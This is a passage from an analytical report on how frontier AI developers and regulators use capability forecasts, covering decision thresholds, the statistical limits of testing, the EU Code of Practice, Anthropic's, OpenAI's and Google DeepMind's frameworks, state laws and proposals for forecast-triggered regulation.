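and subtract the harm that would occur without AI. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at some attack, 2% succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage, for a total of $200 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $450 million, and the model is responsible for $250 million of it. The researchers multiply such figures by an exposure factor for the type of release, since anyone can copy and modify a model with open weights.

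For cyberattacks they could carry out the calculation, but most of the inputs are their own assumptions. Even the starting point, the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, is uncertain, at about $500 billion with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. For automated AI research they proposed a threshold based on the rate of AI progress instead of on harm.

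In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds, because companies can measure capability more reliably than risk. Forecasters can then be scored on how well they predict whether models will reach the thresholds, but the thresholds themselves will be wrong if companies misjudge how capability relates to harm.

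Coverage is the hardest requirement to meet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on precise short-term questions may do badly on vague long-term ones. A good record on one-month forecasts is therefore weak support for a forecast that must give six months' notice.

A proper test of a warning rule measures how far ahead it warns and how often it gives false alarms, as well as its accuracy. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tested rules this way on small models, allowing each at most 5% false alarms on training runs in which the ability never appeared. A rule based on training loss and one based on a precursor inside the model were equally accurate at ranking the runs by when the ability would appear. But the precursor typically gave 975 training steps of warning, while the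 loss gave 50.

The same experiments show that a tested rule can easily fail in new conditions. In an artificial language where the precursor was also useful for something else, the precursor gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability could not develop. A rule that combined the precursor with an early change in behaviour gave no false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between precursor and ability, so a forecast of "975 steps later" would have been far off. Developers change their training recipes with nearly every generation of models, and after each change, past coverage may no longer apply.

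No published forecasting model for leading AI systems meets all six requirements. A developer could meet three of them now at modest cost, by keeping complete records, rerunning old models and registering its forecasts. Testing coverage requires years of results, and establishing the link to harm requires research that hardly exists for biology.

### The accuracy each decision demands

A forecast that falls short of this standard can still be good enough for some decisions. The table continues the example in which an unprotected model causes an average loss of $10 billion. All the amounts are invented.

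| Decision | Cost | Loss at stake | Probability at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a test forward | $1 million | $20 million | 5% |
| Start work on safeguards | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| Stop a training run | $4 billion | $10 billion | 40% |
| Skip an evaluation | $10 million saved | $10 billion | 0.1% |

Scheduling tests requires the least forecast accuracy. An unnecessary test wastes few resources, and if the developer tests too late, the next scheduled test will usually reveal the problem. A rough trend is enough to decide whether to test every month or every quarter.

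Developers need a reasonable estimate of the forecast's width to decide whether to start work on safeguards, as the 7% and 23% forecasts show. But they can work in stages. Design and planning might cost $50 million of the $1 billion and shorten later preparation, so they are worth starting at a much lower probability than construction.

A developer deciding whether to stop a training run needs an accurate central prediction. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points and predicts a score 1 point below the threshold, the chance of crossing is 40%. If that prediction is 2 points too low, the true chance is 60%. Stopping a run unnecessarily could cost billions, and so could continuing one that should be stopped. Because a model in training already exists, the developer can pause and test the latest saved copy for far less than it would cost to abandon the run. The developer should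 use the forecast to decide whether to test, and the test result to decide whether to continue. This doesn't work if the training itself could be dangerous. The potential loss is then larger, so the developer should stop at a lower probability.

Skipping an evaluation requires the most accurate forecast, because the developer has to be almost sure that the model is safe. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the predicted score must be 12.4 points below the threshold to keep the chance of crossing it to 0.1%. If the true standard deviation is 6 points, that chance is 2%, or 20 times what the developer meant to accept. The same error in the standard deviation would hardly affect a decision to stop a training run.

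Nobody could confirm such a small probability from past forecasts. If a forecaster made 20 independent forecasts that models would stay below a threshold, and all were right, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct forecasts in a row. A few dozen results are informative for a decision that depends on a probability of 10%.

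The known errors also tend to be underestimates of capability. Better elicitation and faster progress both make a model more capable than expected, and most recent forecasts of mathematics and software abilities were too low. This tendency is a reason to trust forecasts that a model will be dangerous more, and forecasts that it will be safe less.

A developer that acts cautiously on a forecast usually still tests the model and finds out whether the forecast was right. One that skips the test may learn that the forecast was wrong only when someone misuses the model, and it also loses the result that would have improved the next forecast.

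A forecast can therefore justify caution without being accurate enough to replace a test. A developer can reasonably rely on a forecast instead of a test when the model is far weaker than ones the developer has already tested thoroughly.

### The case for tests and fixed limits

Some critics would give forecasts a smaller role, or none. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to use instead. For asteroids, such a theory lets scientists estimate how often large impacts occur from thousands of small ones.

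A forecaster's overall record is little help in judging their estimates of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second could overestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. These numbers are so large partly because the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone could collect about AI.

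This is a strong argument against using a forecast to establish that a risk is tiny, and against the estimate of *L* in the cost-loss rule. It is much weaker against forecasts of whether the next model will pass a given score, because such events are neither unique nor extremely rare, and the results arrive within months. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy, where governments must justify policies to the people they burden, and accept that forecasts may help companies.

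Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, describes two further problems. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, someone who always predicts no disaster will have a better record than someone who correctly predicts 2%, until the disaster happens, after 50 years on average. If a forecast of danger leads people to prevent the harm, nobody can tell whether the forecast was right. Developers can partly avoid the second problem by forecasting test scores, since most safeguards reduce the harm a model does without lowering its measured ability.

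Rare harms are hard to rule out even by waiting for the model and testing it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many harmless answers a regulator should require. Suppose a dangerous model would answer 1% of test prompts harmfully and an acceptable one 0.5%. A regulator who thinks the model is equally likely to be either, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs 915 answers, all harmless. If the two rates are a hundred times lower, the regulator needs about 92,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

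Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence. If a campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, three independent failed campaigns are enough for the same regulator. But evaluators rarely publish how often their methods succeed against a model known to have the ability, so a failed attack is hard to interpret.

Forecasts can make such tests more efficient by giving the regulator a starting probability that the model is dangerous. In the 1% case, the regulator needs about 400 harmless answers instead of 915 if that probability is 7%, and about 675 if it is 23%. The regulator still has to test the model, but can use the forecast to decide how much testing to do.

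Tests also come late, so a developer that relies on them alone must be willing to withhold a dangerous model for the six months it takes to build safeguards. If it is willing, a forecast mainly helps it avoid that delay. But withholding the model doesn't remove the risk of theft or any danger that arises during training. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can indicate "the latest point at which action must be taken", which may be too late to begin preparing.

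If parties agree in advance how to respond when a test result crosses a fixed limit, they don't need to predict when that will happen. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments of this kind. It also recommends that governments develop response capabilities useful in many different crises, in addition to ranking threats by likelihood. It cites as a warning the British government, which ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020 but did not prepare for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

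In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities against scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. In most cases they judged that a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared beforehand. The ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules. Each result is based on at most two ratings, so the ranking is only illustrative. The approach would still shorten preparation whichever threat arrived first.

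Setting a trigger for safety measures still requires forecasts, because someone has to decide how far below the dangerous level to set it. This safety margin depends on the pace of progress and the size of forecast errors. A fixed limit on training compute also relies on a forecast of algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained at the limit two years from now will have nine times the effective compute of one trained at the limit today.

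### The cost of waiting

Sarma and colleagues reject postponing action until forecasts improve, because experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the question. They recommend basing security measures on the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being caught unprepared would be much worse than building the capacity to evaluate models earlier than needed.

In the earlier example, an index that rises 12 points a year would gain about 40 points in the three years or more that it takes to collect 20 results. That is more than four times the distance to the threshold, so the developer would need a forecast long before the method was well tested.

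Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that acting early can also do harm. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back defensive uses of AI, and discourage research, a loss that nobody can measure. The argument that disasters cost more than precautions could also justify almost any amount of spending, but the cost-loss rule sets a limit. If the average loss is $10 billion, a 7% forecast justifies spending up to $700 million on safeguards, and a 23% forecast up to $2.3 billion.

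## What safety frameworks and laws ask of forecasts

Several safety rules that apply to leading AI developers in December 2026 rely on forecasts, but none specifies how accurate a forecast must be or requires developers to score their past forecasts. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most demanding forecasting provisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each use forecasts differently in their policies.

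| Rule | Role of forecasts | Standard of accuracy | Scoring of past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Date of the next risk tier; part of the safety margin | None, but the margin must allow for uncertainty in assessments | Not required |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Part of the definition of a threshold | None | Not required |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Can trigger safeguards during development | None | Not required |
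| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Implicit in the buffer below a dangerous level | None | Not required |
| California's law, and New York's from January 2027 | None | None | Not required |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. Providers can show that they meet the duties by signing and following the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list of signatories. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still meet the duties. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information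 three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider to divide each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. Under Measure 1.1, the provider must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

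Suppose a provider estimates in December 2026 that it has a 20% chance of reaching its next cyber tier by June 2027 and a 50% chance by December 2027. If safeguards take six months to build and cost a tenth of the loss they would prevent, the provider should start building them immediately. The Code would also accept an estimate of "between 2027 and 2032", which is too wide to determine whether to start then. No measure in the Code limits the width of the range or sets the probability with which it must contain the true date.

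Other measures use forecasts less directly. Measure 3.1 lists forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, compute, data and energy use as one optional way for a provider to gather evidence. Under Measure 3.5, a provider must make "best efforts" after releasing a model to collect information that could improve the estimated dates. At least once a year, a provider must check whether its framework suits how it expects to develop models over the next 12 months. Its report on each model must describe the techniques the provider plans to use over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. Providers choose when to run lighter tests between full assessments, for example after a set time or amount of training compute.

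Measure 4.2 of the Code requires a provider to take measures before proceeding if the risk is unacceptable or if the provider can reasonably foresee that it will "soon" be unacceptable. A forecast can therefore require action. But the Code doesn't define "soon", so a company that needs six months to build safeguards could still decide that a tier it expects to reach in five months is not "soon".

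Measure 4.1 comes closest to a standard of accuracy. It requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, and gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example of what to take into account. A provider with a record of large errors would therefore need a wider margin. But providers can only calculate their past accuracy if they have kept and scored their forecasts, which the Code's measures on assessment and reporting don't require.

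The AI Office could score the forecasts itself, because signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks and every update. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. If each provider gave one date a year for each of the four main risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control), the Office would receive 20 to 60 estimates a year. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, those estimates would carry about as much information as seven to nine independent forecasts, and many would take years to resolve.

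#### Pooled forecasts

The Code allows providers to base their estimates on forecasts made jointly with other providers. In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed producing pooled, anonymised forecasts once or twice a year. A company could contribute to these without revealing its release plans to competitors.

Pooling forecasts would help less than you might expect from the number of companies. If ten providers' dates are each typically off by six months, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be off by about 4.4 months. Each provider also defines its own tiers, so the companies would first have to agree on common milestones. To find out which companies are reliable, the AI Office would need to know who made each forecast, but it could still publish only the combined result.

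The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision on the idea since. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary of the July meeting, mentions monitoring after release and clauses that let a company take more risk because its competitors do, but not forecasts. In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a detailed guide to the part of the Code that covers who within a company is responsible for managing risk. There seems to be no equivalent guide to the forecasting measures.

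Adding one would not require a new law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office can issue guidance and will review the Code at least every two years, so a review is due by about July 2027. Companies that want an example can already look at a sample framework by METR (2025), which estimates when higher tiers may be reached, although METR doesn't consider it state of the art.

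### Anthropic's fourfold rule and its replacement

Anthropic once used effective compute to schedule its tests. Its first policy, in September 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. It also called for a sixfold buffer, so a model should pass only if a model with six times as much effective compute would probably still be below the threshold.

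Together the two numbers left some room for error. A model that had just passed was at least a factor of 6 in effective compute below the threshold. By the next test, its successor could have had 4 times as much effective compute, leaving a factor of 1.5. If effective compute grows 10 to 30 times a year, as the *International AI Safety Report* estimates, the fourfold increase takes about five to seven months, and growth covers the remaining factor of 1.5 in another six to nine weeks.

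The schedule also depended on how the company measured algorithmic efficiency. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute takes eight months to grow fourfold when efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, but about four months when it improves tenfold. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain cover that range.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company thought the risk was minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that quantitative predictions may become necessary later. Both the admission and the warning appear in Anthropic (2026), a page that records changes to the policy.

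The second version of the policy, published that month, kept the fourfold rule but extended the time limit from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve their methods. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold rule.

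Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

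Effective compute currently grows an estimated 10 to 30 times a year, or about 3 to 5.5 times in six months, so the new six-month maximum between reports allows about as much growth as the old fourfold rule. But if progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow 10 to 30 times between reports six months apart. The old rule would have automatically required more frequent tests, whereas under the new one Anthropic has to notice that a model is significantly more capable and publish an extra analysis.

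#### A threshold that includes a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Because an expected doubling counts, a forecast alone can be enough to meet the threshold.

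The policy gives an example of doubling the pace of progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, so effective compute would have to grow 81-fold in a year. Making researchers twice as productive would not count as a doubling. Anthropic compares the new pace with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

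In July Anthropic added that progress must also seem likely to accelerate further. Suppose better methods have become harder to find, so that effective compute would now grow only threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools restore growth to ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, but the threshold is not met because the overall trend has not changed. Anthropic reasons that other factors could keep offsetting the help from AI. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but the company now has to forecast the trend as well as measure it.

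The policy doesn't specify how to make any of these estimates, or how probable a doubling must be before Anthropic "expects" one. This matters when an estimate is close to the threshold of two, as it was in August, when the company's central figure was just below it. If "expects" means more likely than not, a 40% chance of a doubling has no effect under the policy, although it would justify expensive precautions under the cost-loss rule.

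Crossing the threshold requires an outside review of Anthropic's risk report if the public version leaves out important information. It doesn't automatically stop development, but Anthropic would delay development if it had a clear lead over its competitors and could not make a strong case that the risk was contained. Its risk reports must re-examine some past decisions to use models internally. The company also promises to grade its progress towards its published safety goals, but it has made no similar promise about its capability forecasts.

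The definition has also changed twice since February, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A June forecast of when the threshold would be crossed could not be scored fairly against the July definition. To keep a useful record, the company would have to score each forecast against the definition in force when the forecast was made.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

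The strictest part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. A forecast can therefore trigger this requirement before any test confirms the danger. The framework doesn't specify how likely a model must be to reach the Critical level for the requirement to apply.

OpenAI based its August 2026 decision about Astra on test results instead. It reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, given expert assessments and evaluations over the previous few days.

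OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework it wrote for the EU, says that OpenAI treats the best performance it can draw out of a model as a lower bound on what the model can do, and that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did. This works like a safety margin of unstated size. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points, and ruling out a crossing means putting its chance below 5%, then every model predicted to score within 6.6 points of the threshold counts as crossing it. With a 1% cutoff, the margin is 9.3 points.

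The summary sets out the risk tiers, but its sections on assessing risk contain no estimates of when OpenAI will reach the next one. OpenAI may give such estimates to the AI Office in the full version, but outsiders can't score them while they stay confidential.

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous. The size of this buffer reflects an implicit forecast of how much capability can rise between two rounds of tests. The company doesn't have to publish the rate of progress it assumed or check it against later results, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular buffer is still wide enough.

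### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds, assess models against them and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework can include capability forecasts but doesn't have to. Whether the Act covers a developer depends partly on its plans, because the cutoff of 10²⁶ operations applies to the compute it intends to use on a model as well as what it has already used.

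New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law and doesn't require forecasts either. GovAI notes that company policies such as Anthropic's served as a foundation for both laws and for the EU's rules. Of the three, only the EU's rules require companies to estimate dates.

### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a much larger role for forecasts. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI models as forecasters, with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carried on as planned. If the chance rose above a set level, the developer would have to pause. It could resume once the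 estimated chance of disaster if it resumed had fallen and stayed lower for a fixed period.

Each forecast would be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In one example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The event is a biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029 and that access to the model substantially caused.

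Of the rules and proposals discussed here, only Abaluck's requires a test of accuracy. The system's forecasts would have to be validated against those of human forecasters before the system could trigger anything. Disasters are too rare to test forecasts on, so Abaluck would use more frequent events, such as release dates, scores of unreleased models and smaller security incidents. When the proposal appeared in June, Abaluck found that the best AI forecasters were about as good as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. That gap may have closed since then.

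But success on frequent events doesn't establish accuracy on very rare ones. The pauses would also remove the most useful evidence, because a forecast of what happens if a model is released can be scored only if the developer releases it. With a trigger at 10%, regulators would see the outcomes of forecasts below 10% but rarely of those above, so they would struggle to learn whether the system was pausing development too often.

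A conditional forecast also doesn't measure how much a pause would reduce risk. If the chance of a disaster is 5% with a release and 4% without it, because other models are already available, stopping the release lowers the risk by only one percentage point. Abaluck acknowledges this and argues that the forecasts can show that some action is needed, but not which one.

Abaluck leaves the trigger for later work, giving only the extreme example that a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. Whether a trigger is reached also depends on how risks are combined. One option in the proposal is to use the largest single risk. With three independent risks of 4% each, that method gives 4%, which is below a 10% trigger, although the chance that at least one happens is 11.5%.

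### Companies that forecast their own thresholds

Under all current rules, the company that makes a forecast also pays for acting on it. Abaluck argues that companies have too little incentive to reduce catastrophic risks because most of the damage would fall on others. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $10 million a month to run, so a company that forecasts a threshold crossing six months later than it happens saves $60 million if nothing goes wrong.

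Scoring forecasts would not remove this incentive by itself. Suppose a rule requires a company to spend $1 billion on safeguards if it reports more than a 10% chance of crossing a threshold. A company that privately believes the chance is 23% could report 9.9%. On average, this would raise its Brier score by the square of the difference, or about 0.017. If the regulator fined the company $1 billion times its score, the false report would add only about $17 million to the expected fine. The fine would have to be about $58 billion times the score before honest reporting cost the company less.

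A company can also make its forecasts look good by choosing what to forecast. The Code lets providers define their own tiers, so a provider that sets the next tier far above its models' current capabilities can correctly predict, year after year, that its models won't reach that tier.

It is unclear how strongly companies respond to these incentives. OpenAI's decision on Astra led to a costly pause, even though the company could have waited for firmer evidence. Company leaders have also tended to predict publicly that advances would come sooner than they did, and an impressive date can attract investors and staff. A regulator could compare those public predictions with the dates in the same company's safety framework and ask about any large difference.

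Independent forecasts would be a stronger check, but they need inside information. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter recommended in 2025 that the AI Office set up a foresight unit, because nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier. Abaluck also suggests internal prediction markets in which employees would have to bet money supplied by the company. Staff who know that a model is ahead of schedule could then profit by betting against an official forecast that is too slow. Companies might hide information from outside forecasters, so Abaluck proposes audits of what they hand over, fines, loss of the right to train or release frontier models, and criminal liability for deliberate concealment.
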